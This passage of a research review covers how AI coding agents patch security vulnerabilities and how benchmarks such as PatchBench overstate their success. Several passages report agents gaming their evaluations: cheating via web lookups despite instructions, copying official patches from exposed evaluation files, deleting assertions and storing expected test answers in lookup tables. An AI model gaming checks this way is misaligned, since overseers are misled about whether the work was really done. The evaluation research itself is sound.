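In the same study, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of AI judges found that three of them cheated on between 20% and 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so the figures are rough. This result may matter more for removing planted code than the study's first result, because an agent that did this while rebuilding a malicious package would be consulting the code it was supposed to avoid.

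### Delete, rebuild or go back

Often the simplest way to get rid of planted code is to return to a version from before the attack. Each option fails in its own way:

| | Delete the malicious lines | Rebuild from behaviour | Return to an earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Source code that the model can read and understand | A component whose work shows in what it returns | A version known to be clean |
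| When planted code survives | The model overlooks it or takes it for normal code | It affects a recorded output | The attack began earlier than anyone realised |
| What legitimate behaviour may disappear | Whatever the model deletes by mistake | Side effects and anything the inputs missed | Features and fixes added since that version |

When an attacker has compromised one release of an established package, as with strong_password and ctx, going back to an earlier release is usually the best choice. It takes minutes, and the earlier release has already worked for thousands of users, while code a model has just written has no such record. The main drawback is that the earlier release may contain vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed. Somebody then has to reapply those fixes without bringing back the planted code.

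Singla and Davis point out that a rebuilt component doesn't automatically receive later security fixes from the original project, so its new owner has to watch for them and decide which ones apply.

Going back to a clean version isn't always possible. When left-pad disappeared from the npm registry, there was no earlier release to download, and projects needed a saved copy or a replacement. The people behind the XZ Utils backdoor had already been contributing to the project, so users had to decide how far back to trust the code. If a developer plants a logic bomb in the first version of a company's own program, no clean version exists. The company has to delete the malicious lines or have the component rewritten, preferably from a description of what it was supposed to do.

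## In what ways do patches go wrong?

It is easy to catch a patch that doesn't compile or doesn't stop the original attack. Most of the single-prompt patches in Al-Maamari's study failed in one of these two ways. Agents can check for both problems and try again, so their finished patches tend to fail in less visible ways, with another input still reaching the flaw or the program no longer doing what its users expect.

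### 630 patches, checked by hand

*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) counts these less visible failures in detail. It comes from Team Atlanta, a Georgia Tech group that competed in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US defence research agency DARPA held for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities automatically. The study used 63 crashes in 24 open-source C and Java projects from the competition's final. The vulnerabilities were written for the competition, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the fixes.

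Team Atlanta tested ten configurations, pairing four agent programs (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot) with five models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro). Each agent got the code, the crashing input and the crash log, and had up to three attempts. After each attempt, an automatic check compiled the patched project, ran its existing tests and replayed the crash. If a step failed, the agent saw the error before trying again. Team members then read all 630 patches and cross-checked 456.

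The best configurations correctly patched about 45 of the 63 crashes (71%), and the weakest about 36 (57%). The 2025 baseline, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, patched 33 (52%). The baseline comes from a 2026 paper on the competition, also titled *SoK* but separate from the survey of repair methods mentioned earlier. The comparison may understate progress, because the baseline combines three runs per crash and each 2026 configuration ran once. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent program. All of these models now have successors.

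Even with the best configuration, about 20% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, and with the weakest, about 40% were. Team Atlanta sorted all 145 of these wrong patches by type of error. Some patches count in more than one row.

| Problem | Patches |
|---|---|
| Altered or broken functionality | 55 |
| Symptom treated instead of the root cause | 38 |
| Incomplete or weak guard | 28 |
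| Wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Wrong security strategy | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed about correctness | 4 |

All 145 wrong patches were for just 34 of the crashes, an average of more than four per crash. Some flaws are evidently easy to patch wrongly, whichever agent does it.

The mix of problems also depends on the agent. In *ContraFix*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) classified C and C++ vulnerability patches that had passed a benchmark's checks. Of 150 patches from AgenticRepair, an agent running GPT-5.2, 81 changed or rejected valid behaviour and 22 were incomplete. Of 184 patches from the researchers' own system, running GPT-5-mini, 33 changed or rejected valid behaviour and 44 were incomplete. AgenticRepair's patches edited over twice as many separate places in the code, which gave them more chances to break something.

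Shen and colleagues found four recurring patterns in PatchBench, among patches that stopped the PoC but failed fuller checks:

- The agent adds an incomplete check near the crash.
- It changes code in the wrong place, which stops the crash but leaves or causes wrong output.
- It deletes the operation that crashes, or the whole feature.
- It adds a check so broad that it rejects valid input.

The most common fault was an incomplete check near the crash, which appeared in 41 of the 81 faulty patches from Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. This fault is probably less common outside PatchBench, because the benchmark includes only flaws whose fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report.

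### Guarding the symptom

In the mruby example described earlier, an agent guarded against the crash instead of fixing the compiler. The flaw involves assigning to part of a string, as in `s[0, 5] = "Hello"`. mruby handles this as a function call, with the assigned value as one of the arguments.

The compiler translates Ruby code into simple instructions called bytecode, which the virtual machine carries out. If there are 14 or fewer arguments, each goes into its own slot, called a register, while 15 or more should go into a single register as an array.

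The crash happens like this:

1. A program makes an assignment with 13 ordinary arguments and a keyword argument (one passed by name). With the assigned value, that makes 15, so the compiler should pack them.
2. The compiler correctly works out that packing should start at 13 ordinary arguments, since the other two bring the total to 15. But the line that decides whether to pack tests for 14, which is the right number only when there is no keyword argument. The compiler doesn't pack.
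3. The bytecode now passes 15 separate arguments. This is the mistake, but nothing has crashed yet.
4. The virtual machine sees that there are 15 arguments and expects an array. It treats the ordinary value in the first register as an array's address and reads memory it shouldn't.
5. The sanitizer stops the program and lists the functions that were running. The compiler isn't on the list, because it had already finished.

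The developers corrected step 2, while the agent made step 4 check that the value is an array.

That check covers only one of several routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment to part of an array still crashes. A second PoC that makes such an assignment would expose this problem. The check also does nothing if the first argument is a real array, which the virtual machine then unpacks as though it were the full argument list. This doesn't cause a crash, so exposing it requires comparing the program's output with that of a correctly patched version.

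An agent may patch only the symptom even after it has identified the root cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque et al., 2026) describes a flaw in the audio library libsndfile. One compressed audio format stores sound in blocks, each with a short header. The length of the rest of the block must be a multiple of 4 bytes times the number of channels (8 bytes for stereo). If a malicious file declares a block size that breaks this rule, the decoder writes past the end of its buffer.

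Codex stated the rule correctly, but after reading more of the surrounding code, it dropped the idea and limited each write at the point of the crash. The researchers' own agent, Kumushi, added the missing rule to the code that sets up the decoder, so the library rejects the bad file. Both patches would pass a test that only checks for a crash, but only Kumushi's would pass one that requires an error message for the malformed file. *CodeMechanic* (2026), an audit of patches from three repair systems, has a separate category for patches that prevent the bad memory access but may silently mishandle malformed input.

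The libsndfile patch was one of 153 Codex patches that stopped both the PoC and the crashing variants found in 12 hours of fuzzing, and also passed the developers' tests. Reviewers judged that 34 of the 153 fixed only a symptom, including 13 that added a guard at the crash site.

Other symptom fixes are simpler. In Team Atlanta's study, some agents enlarged a buffer when the real mistake was an off-by-one error in a size calculation. The competition paper describes agents that responded to an infinite loop by limiting the number of iterations. A functional test would expose that limit only if it used a valid input that needs more iterations than the patch allows.

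### Leaving other routes open

A patch can fix the right problem but not everywhere it occurs. In the chemistry library RDKit, Codex resized one array just before the point where it overflowed. Shen and colleagues fuzzed around the original proof of concept and found other crashing inputs that carried the same malformed values into different arrays.

The media library GPAC has several functions that update the same table of samples. Liu, Li and colleagues' system added a check to the function that appends a sample size, the one the PoC had used. The function that appends a chunk and the one that updates a sample needed the same check, but the system didn't add it there. A good test would call each function with the same kind of bad data.

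Attackers can also avoid a check by taking a different path through the same function. ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chatbots, displayed HTML from a model without making it safe, so an attacker could run a script in a user's browser. According to *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), an agent's patch blocked three variants of the attack by making the HTML safe in the loop that normally converts messages. But if a message had already been wrapped for display, the function returned early and skipped the loop. A security test with a wrapped message would have caught this.

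Sometimes the check is in the right place but too weak. Some agents in Team Atlanta's study limited how much memory a program could request, but set the limit so high that an attacker could still request a huge amount. A test with a value just under the new limit would show this.

The same study included a variant of a vulnerability in Log4j 2, a Java logging library. An attacker could put an address in a log message and make the library look it up through a Java feature called JNDI. The correct fix was to disable these lookups, but many agents wrote patches that still allowed them over certain protocols. To catch this, the security test has to try the protocols that the patch allows, as well as the one in the proof-of-concept exploit.

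Patches often block the original exploit without fully fixing the vulnerability. Iranmanesh and colleagues took 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java code and had an agent attack patches that had already stopped the original exploit. In 41% of runs, the agent found a different working exploit for the same vulnerability.

### Rejecting valid input

A check can also block too much. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two end points. The function checked whether both end points were text by adding their type codes. Text has code 6, so two text end points add up to 12, but so do types 5 and 7. The function therefore treated a number as text and crashed on certain mixed inputs.

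An automated repair system stopped a crash in PHP's `range` function by making it raise an error unless both end points were text. The patch passed PHP's existing tests. But PHP deliberately accepts a mixture of numbers and text, and the call that had crashed, `range(9.9, '0')`, was legitimate and should return ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The developers' fix sends mixed inputs to the code for numbers. The generated patch fails the developers' new test, which checks that the same call returns those ten numbers.

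Liu, Li and colleagues found a similar mistake in a patch for the image library OpenJPEG. Files in one image format begin with the width, the height and the largest colour value, which may be on one line or spread over several. The patch blocked a malicious file by rejecting every file that didn't have all three values on one line. A functional test using a valid file with these values on several lines would expose the mistake.

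In PatchBench, overly broad checks were less frequent than overly narrow ones.

### Deleting the feature

nDPI is a library that identifies network traffic. To stop a buffer overflow in it, the AIxCC agent Buttercup deleted the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted TLS connections. The PoC no longer worked because the dangerous copying never took place, but neither did the useful work. Any functional test that checks this information for an ordinary TLS connection would fail.

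Deletion is sometimes the right repair. If a program releases the same memory twice, a developer can often remove the second release. Deletion can also be right for planted code. The AIxCC final included some backdoors that the organisers had labelled with a "flag" string, and the competition paper lists them among the easy cases that basic agents could patch by deleting the code. Neither those agents nor the finalists' systems patched another backdoor, whose code was disguised and crashed the Java virtual machine.

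### Changing the output

Some patches accept all valid inputs but process them differently. Assimp, a library for importing 3D models, had a loop that skipped invalid faces (the flat surfaces that make up a model) without advancing a counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces returned and the layout of the model. PatchBench caught the error by importing harmless files with both the agent's patch and a reference patch and comparing the results.

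In Team Atlanta's study, several agents correctly checked whether a pointer was null but then made the function return immediately, which skipped work it still had to do. Catching this requires a functional test that checks the results of the skipped work.

The competition paper describes two more faulty patches. One, in an image library, mishandled the neighbouring pixels used in colour conversion, so the colours at the edges were wrong. The other was meant to stop an archive from writing files outside the target directory. It only needed to check where relative symbolic links led, but it replaced them with absolute ones, which, unlike relative links, may break if somebody moves the whole folder. The projects' functional tests missed both changes, but comparing the converted pixels or extracted links with those from a reference patch would expose them.

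### Trusting the wrong value

One challenge involved the network analyser Wireshark. The vulnerable code used the function `tvb_reported_length` to determine how much memory to use. This function returns the length stated in the packet, which the sender can set to any value. Many agents kept using the same function in their patches.

Such a patch can look sensible to a reader who doesn't know Wireshark, because it checks a length. A tester can show that the check doesn't work by sending a packet whose stated length is greater than its actual length.

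### Adding a new flaw

A patch may also introduce a new flaw. The competition paper describes a patch for systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, that removed a call that releases memory. The program then leaked memory, and an attacker who could trigger the leak repeatedly might eventually make it run out. A sanitizer that detects leaks would find this if a test ran the affected code. In a patch for the network proxy Shadowsocks, an extra `break` statement made part of the encoding logic unreachable. A functional test would catch this only if it used that part of the logic.

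New memory errors seem to be fairly rare. When Shen and colleagues ran harmless inputs through the patched programs, the 11 agents' patches triggered no new sanitizer errors in 95.7% of tasks on average. A sanitizer wouldn't detect some other flaws, such as a missing permission check.

### What causes these failures?

Researchers have measured some of the causes, but others are inferences from what the agents did.

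**Crash reports.** Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 known vulnerabilities from an older benchmark, SEC-bench. In 81% of cases, its patch edited a function listed in the crash trace. That is often the right place, since the developers' own fixes were there in roughly 70% of cases. More worryingly, for the 92 vulnerabilities that developers had fixed elsewhere, 64% of the agent's patches edited a function in the trace and still stopped the PoC.

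These figures measure where the agent made its changes, but they don't prove that the crash report led it there. Experiments that change what the agent knows provide better evidence. When Liu, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only the original failure report, its patches passed the benchmark's checks for 48.0% of 200 vulnerabilities. They then added comparisons of similar inputs that did and didn't crash. For a different mruby flaw, for example, a call with 62 arguments was safe and one with 63 crashed, because the program didn't make sure it had enough stack space. With this better evidence about the cause, the pass rate rose to 74.8%, although not every patch that passed was correct.

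Patches can fail because the model was given wrong information. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports a study in which models succeeded 65% of the time with correct initial guidance and 15.2% with incorrect guidance. Crash reports can also be misleading. For Mongoose, a networking library, the reports named the original source files, but the build used a merged copy of them. Agents patched the original files and missed the copy.

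It's less clear why agents stay near the crash instead of looking further. Yu and colleagues suggest that models use standard fixes, such as null checks and bounds checks, because those usually suit the flaws involved. Wang, Basque and colleagues attribute the problem to irrelevant code that builds up as an agent explores. They studied 24 bugs that the repair agent PatchAgent had failed to patch in ten runs each. For 9 bugs, it never found or examined the right place. For another 9, it looked at the right line but edited something else. They observed these failures directly, but inferred that other code had distracted the agent.

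**Some patches fail to compile because the model lacks context.** In Team Atlanta's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve*, the coding agent Aider tried 20 times to patch a flaw in the web server nginx, and only 5 of the patches compiled. When the researchers supplied two missing type definitions, 18 of 20 compiled. These figures measure only whether the patches compiled.

Another of their examples shows that missing context can also make a patch incorrect. A simplified version of nginx stored its feature settings in 128 bits, one per feature, but a faulty check accepted feature numbers up to 1,023. A model given only the storage code might lower the limit to 128 settings. That would prevent the overflow, but a constant in a header file sets the number of features at 64, so the patch should reject any number above 63. Team Atlanta found that patches consistently failed when the model didn't have this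 constant.

**Rewards for passing visible tests.** Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their code passes tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that if a wrong solution passes, training reinforces whatever produced it. A model trained this way might learn to stop the proof-of-concept exploit without fixing the underlying flaw.

There is good evidence for this effect in general programming. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 controlled training experiments. Repairing faulty tests during training reduced how often models earned the reward without solving the task, from 36.9% to 0.06%. *SpecBench* (2026) found that every model it tested could pass all the visible tests on long programming tasks but did worse on hidden tests. In extreme cases, agents stored the expected answers in a lookup table instead of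 writing the program.

Neither study tested security patches, so the claim that these rewards cause symptom guards is an inference. An agent might also stop at a guard because the PoC is the only security check it can run. The PatchBench prompt explicitly asked agents to fix the root cause, but incomplete guards were still the most common failure, so instructions alone aren't enough to prevent them.

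## How much do the usual tests miss?

Evaluations usually check a patch by replaying the original PoC, and the better ones also run the project's existing tests. Many patches that pass these checks fail stricter tests. In PatchBench, about 45% of the patches that stopped the PoC failed, across all 11 agents. In a study by Yu and colleagues, 42% of the patches that passed both of the usual checks failed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) reports that 33% of the PoC-stopping patches from Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model tested, failed. Some of these failures may be due to the tests, because a strict test can also reject a correct patch.

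### How PatchBench works

Shen and colleagues released PatchBench in September 2026. They were worried that agents could score well without understanding a flaw, either by remembering the developers' fix or by blocking the crash at the point where it showed. They started from ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, and prepared each task in four steps:

1. They kept only flaws whose fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent couldn't find the right place just by reading the report.
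2. They moved each flaw into a newer version of the same project. Reversing the developers' fix gives a change that creates the flaw, and they looked for the newest version where this change still fitted and the PoC still caused the same crash.
3. They rewrote the code around the flaw without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or moving a condition into a new function. A patch recalled from training would no longer fit.
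4. They prepared a reference patch by hand, removing any unrelated changes from the developers' fix. If the original fix didn't address the root cause, they dropped the task.

Some official fixes don't address the root cause. ARVO lists one commit to the graphics library Skia as the fix for a buffer overflow, but the commit only changed the format in which the fuzzer's input is read. The PoC stopped working, but the overflow remained.

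The finished benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 projects and covers 16 types of flaw. Each agent received the project, the PoC, the sanitizer's report and commands to build the program and rerun the PoC. Agents had no web access and could spend up to $5 per task.

To get more test inputs, Shen and colleagues ran two fuzzers on each vulnerable program for ten minutes each. One followed the PoC's route through the code, then branched off at different points, and produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. The other, an ordinary fuzzer, produced a median of 4. The researchers then ran every input on both the vulnerable program and the version with the reference patch. Inputs that crashed only the vulnerable version became security tests, and inputs that crashed neither became functional tests.

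A patch solved a task if it met all of these conditions:

- None of the crashing inputs, including the original PoC, caused a sanitizer error any more. The program could either reject the input or process it safely.
- None of the harmless inputs caused a sanitizer error.
- For each harmless input, the program's final output matched that of the reference version. Depending on the program, the output might be decoded values, a parsed object or the contents of a file.
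- The program passed every unit test (a test of one small part of a program) that the reference version passed.

### What the extra checks found

The table gives each agent's results as a percentage of the 213 tasks. "Behaviour kept" covers the last three conditions, and a solved task meets all four. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck are the top three systems from the AIxCC competition.

| Agent | PoC stopped | All crashing inputs stopped | Behaviour kept | Solved |
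|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis, both of these models | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
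| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 48.8 | 60.6 | 31.5 |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Average | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

On average, the agents stopped the PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%, so testing with the PoC alone overstates success by a factor of 1.83. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the PoC in 207 tasks and solved 126.

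The share of PoCs stopped is also a poor way to rank the agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 came fourth on that measure but eighth on tasks solved. It stopped 96.2% of PoCs, compared with 77.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks.

The PoC score also doesn't reflect how hard the tasks are. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 97.3% of the PoCs on the older benchmark SEC-bench, which includes many flaws that developers fixed near the crash, and 97.2% on PatchBench, which leaves those flaws out.

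When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, the share of tasks Codex solved rose only slightly, from 59.2% to 61.5%. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved at the $5 limit.

The AIxCC systems did worse than general-purpose agents that used the same models, even though Atlantis could spend $20 per task. Shen and colleagues partly blame procedures designed around older, weaker models. One component of Atlantis, for example, limits every patch to a single function. RoboDuck also ended some runs when a patch didn't apply, so its low scores are weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol.

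Most other evaluations don't compare outputs. When Shen and colleagues left out this check and kept everything else, the solved rate rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points, and by 4.7 to 11.3 points for individual agents. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only this check. The researchers read all 18 and judged that none properly fixed the flaw. Fifteen changed the wrong part of the program, and three rejected valid input.

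Some bad patches passed even the full set of checks. Reviewers found that 7.1% of Codex's accepted patches and 6.8% of Atlantis's left part of the root cause in place. Codex had 9 such patches out of 126, and excluding them would lower its solved rate to about 55%. These patches changed the program in ways that none of the test inputs exercised.

PatchBench probably overstates how often the PoC misleads in ordinary work, because it leaves out the flaws that are best fixed near the crash. Shen and colleagues didn't run the fuller checks on a representative sample, so we don't know how large the gap between the PoC and those checks would be in ordinary work.

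### Did the agents remember the fix?

Like the single-prompt models, agents may be recalling published fixes. To estimate how often this happens, Shen and colleagues compared patches for the 300 SEC-bench tasks with the developers' own.

Their measure, DiffBLEU, scores the similarity of two patches from 0 to 1. The changed lines account for 60% of the score. It treats added and removed lines separately, ignores comments and the wording of messages, and gives extra weight to programming keywords. The other 40% depends on how closely the surrounding code matches in structure and in how values pass between variables.

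The researchers counted a patch as probably memorised if it scored above 0.75. They tested this threshold on 100 patches that three security researchers had labelled by hand. Every patch above the threshold was substantially similar to the developers' version, compared with 1.1% of those below it.

They then compared models working alone with agents built on the same models. A model working alone saw only the code that the developers had changed and couldn't run anything.

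| Model | Similar patches, model alone | Similar patches, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

In one task from the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same check in the same place as the developers did. Its error message was slightly different, and it also changed the limit of a loop.

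Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing the whole project helps a model recall the fix. But agents can also test and revise their patches, so they probably write more correct ones. Correct patches for a small flaw often look alike. DiffBLEU can't show whether a model remembered the fix or repaired the code well, because the people who checked the measure were judging similarity. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove memorisation without knowing what the models were trained on.

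On PatchBench, where the flaws were relocated and rewritten, the share of similar patches fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the same three agents. The drop is consistent with memory having helped the agents before, but the tasks were also harder. About 40% of the patches scored exactly zero because they edited none of the same places as the reference patch.

### Tests that maintainers write for a fix

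Building a benchmark like PatchBench takes a lot of work. It is easier to get strict tests from the project itself, because maintainers often add a test when they fix a flaw. Such a test typically runs something close to the PoC and checks how the program behaves now that it no longer crashes.

The form of the test depends on the project. For Exiv2, a tool that reads image metadata, the test opens the malicious file and compares the printed text and exit code with the expected ones. For the data library HDF5, it checks the value returned by each call. For Python, it checks that the call `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` raises a `TypeError`.

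In their March 2026 study, Yu and colleagues collected 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects whose maintainers had written tests of this kind. They ran three repair systems, PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent, with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 separately. Each of the six combinations made five attempts at each vulnerability, 6,270 in all.

| Result | Patches | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
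| Stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests | 2,952 | 47.1% |
| Also passed the maintainers' new tests | 1,702 | 27.1% |
| Also did not evade a check, according to reviewers | 1,530 | 24.4% |

Of the 2,952 patches that passed the usual checks, 1,250 failed the new tests. The success rate of the best combination, PatchAgent with Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 83.5% to 50.1%.

Yu and colleagues compared the rejected patches with the developers' fixes. They attributed 680 rejections to violating the program's specification, 515 to repairing the wrong place, and 55 to poor coding. One of the 55 was a patch for LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, where an addition could produce a result too large for its variable. The patch did the addition and then checked whether the result was larger than the original number. A C++ compiler may assume that such an overflow never happens, so it can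 delete the check as unnecessary.

Generating many patches and picking one that passes the usual checks wouldn't always help. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, at least one patch passed those checks, but no such patch passed the maintainers' tests. For another 31%, every patch that passed the usual checks also passed the maintainers' tests, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the flaw.

Even among the 1,702 patches that passed the maintainers' tests, 172 evaded a check instead of fixing the fault. Some reserved far more memory than the program needed, so that a faulty position would still fall inside it. Others deleted an assertion (a line that stops the program if something impossible has happened) or changed a variable just before it so that the assertion would hold. If we also count these 172 as wrong, 48% of the patches that passed the usual checks were wrong.

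Evidence from ordinary bugs is similar. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that writes extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose tests come from the original fixes. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. The top agent fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task from Django, a Python web framework, the program had to convert a password to text before using it. The original test only tried passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

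### Newer models

Yu and colleagues used models from 2025. Le and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026 with three generations of Claude, on 112 bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. Two of the three researchers on the later study also worked on the earlier one, so the two results aren't fully independent.

After each repair, the researchers built the program, ran the proof of concept ten times to catch intermittent crashes, and then ran the existing tests followed by the maintainers' new ones.

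| Model | PoC stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed | PoC stopped but new tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 bugs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 bugs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 bugs |

The newest of these models was clearly better on both measures. But on 33 bugs, it would still have passed a PoC-only evaluation while failing the maintainers' tests, only five fewer than the oldest model. Anthropic has since released stronger models. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences could be chance.

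Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests did little to distinguish good patches from bad ones. Le and colleagues illustrate this with the PHP `range()` bug described earlier, where only the maintainers' new test exposes the patch that rejects mixed inputs.

Functional tests can also miss security failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) sorts such failures by coding agents into ten types. In some, the agent left out a security control the code needed. In others, it added only part of a defence or introduced a new vulnerability.

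### Scores that depend on the test setup

Le and colleagues also identified nine pitfalls in the way researchers run these evaluations. Three of them let an agent look up the answer: internet access, a project history that contains the fix, and file permissions that expose it. They observed each of these with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- One bug was in a Go package for xz compression, and the agent had web search. After reading the bug report, it made four web requests, the last of which fetched the official fix. Its patch passed both the PoC and the maintainers' test.
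- Another was in bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from HTML. The report mentioned that an earlier bug had come back. The agent searched the project's history for the earlier fix, found the change it needed and copied it almost line for line.
- In a PHP task, the agent could read the folder that held the evaluation's own files, including the official patch. Its edits were identical to that patch.

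Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would sensibly search the history too. But when an agent does so, the result doesn't measure whether it can work out a repair. An agent with a shell can still search the history when web search is switched off, so Gatti Pinheiro left the shell out of CVE-Bench.

Two other pitfalls make good agents look bad. The first is hidden behaviour that uses up the time limit. Claude Code tried to check each command's safety with a second model, but the researchers' setup had no connection to that model, so every command was delayed by about two minutes. The delays mattered most on large projects that need many commands.

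The second is a clash between the agent's tests and the evaluation's. In Fiber, a web framework for Go, the agent fixed the flaw correctly and updated an existing test to cover it. The maintainers had changed the same lines of the test file, so the evaluation software couldn't insert their version and recorded the correct patch as a failure. In one full run, clashes like this affected about 32% of cases, while faulty permissions affected about 5%.

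The remaining four pitfalls concern what the prompt contains and what the score measures. For C and C++, adding instructions to the prompt on how to build and test the project raised the share of PoCs that Claude Sonnet 4.0 stopped from 72% to 92%, but the share of maintainers' tests passed rose only from 28% to 36%. With just 25 bugs, the second increase is two patches. The instructions made little difference for Go and Rust, where nearly all projects use standard commands, so a benchmark's mix of languages also affects its scores.

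The form of the PoC matters in the same way. In Go, the PoC was a short readable program, and showing it to the agent raised the share of PoCs stopped from 69.4% to 95.2%. The pass rate on the maintainers' tests again rose much less, from 41.9% to 48.4%. In C and C++, where the PoC was usually an unreadable data file, showing it to the agent changed neither figure. The last pitfall is relying on the PoC alone to decide whether a patch is correct.

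Le and colleagues then reviewed 13 existing benchmarks and datasets. None of the five used with LLM agents dealt with all nine pitfalls. SEC-bench, for example, keeps the full project history and allows internet connections by default. Shen and colleagues ran their memorisation study on SEC-bench. If their agents could access the history, they may have copied some of the patches that resemble the developers'. That would also help explain why the models working alone produced fewer such patches.

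*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests that buyers ask vendors whether the maintainers' tests were part of the score, whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history, what information the prompt included about building and testing, and how the vendor counted timeouts and other setup errors.

### Tests that reject correct patches

A test can also be so specific to one fix that it rejects others that work. For example, the XML library libxml2 has tests that compare error messages with stored text. A patch that safely rejected a malformed file but worded the error message differently would presumably fail these tests, although it would be just as secure.

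Whether such a failure should count against the model depends on the information available to it. PHP's manual describes how `range()` treats a mixture of numbers and text, so a model can reasonably lose credit for breaking that behaviour. But it can't be expected to produce the exact wording of an error message that the maintainers hadn't written yet.

Several benchmarks have had this problem. Gatti Pinheiro corrected five overly strict tests in CVE-Bench, which raised every model's score. PatchEval, presented in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2025), had tests that fitted particular patches too closely. Its maintainers released a corrected version, PatchEval-Verified, in July 2026, with tests meant to check whether the flaw is gone, however the model removed it.

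Comparing two programs' internal values can cause the same error. Meta's AutoPatchBench compares values inside individual functions. Shen and colleagues object that two correct programs can reach the same result through different intermediate values, so they compare only the final output.

The best measurements of how often tests are too strict come from general programming. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because o3 was less likely to consistently solve tasks with unfair tests. In a separate audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Overly strict tests were one of four main causes, along with tests that covered too little, prompts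 that left out requirements and misleading prompts.

This makes the results from maintainers' tests harder to interpret. Le and colleagues accept that some of these tests may be too narrow, so the 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 could understate how many of its patches were good. Yu and colleagues attributed each of the 1,250 rejected patches to one of three faults, with no category for correct patches that a test wrongly rejected. They also counted a patch as missing the root cause if it changed a different function from the developers' fix, but a flaw can sometimes be fixed correctly in more than one place. The 42% may therefore be somewhat too high. The output comparison in PatchBench looks more reliable on this point, since none of the 18 Codex patches that failed only that check was correct.

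Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, tried to correct both kinds of error before publishing their benchmark of 250 repair tasks. They gave panels of AI judges copies of the patched projects. Each judge could read the code, build the program and run the tests before deciding whether the patch closed the flaw, resisted variations of the attack and kept the program working. When the judges' verdict differed from the test result, people examined the patch. If the test had accepted an incomplete repair, the researchers added another attack. If it had rejected a valid one, they replaced the faulty check with one that tested only the program's behaviour.

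## How well do the strongest agents do, and why do the figures disagree?

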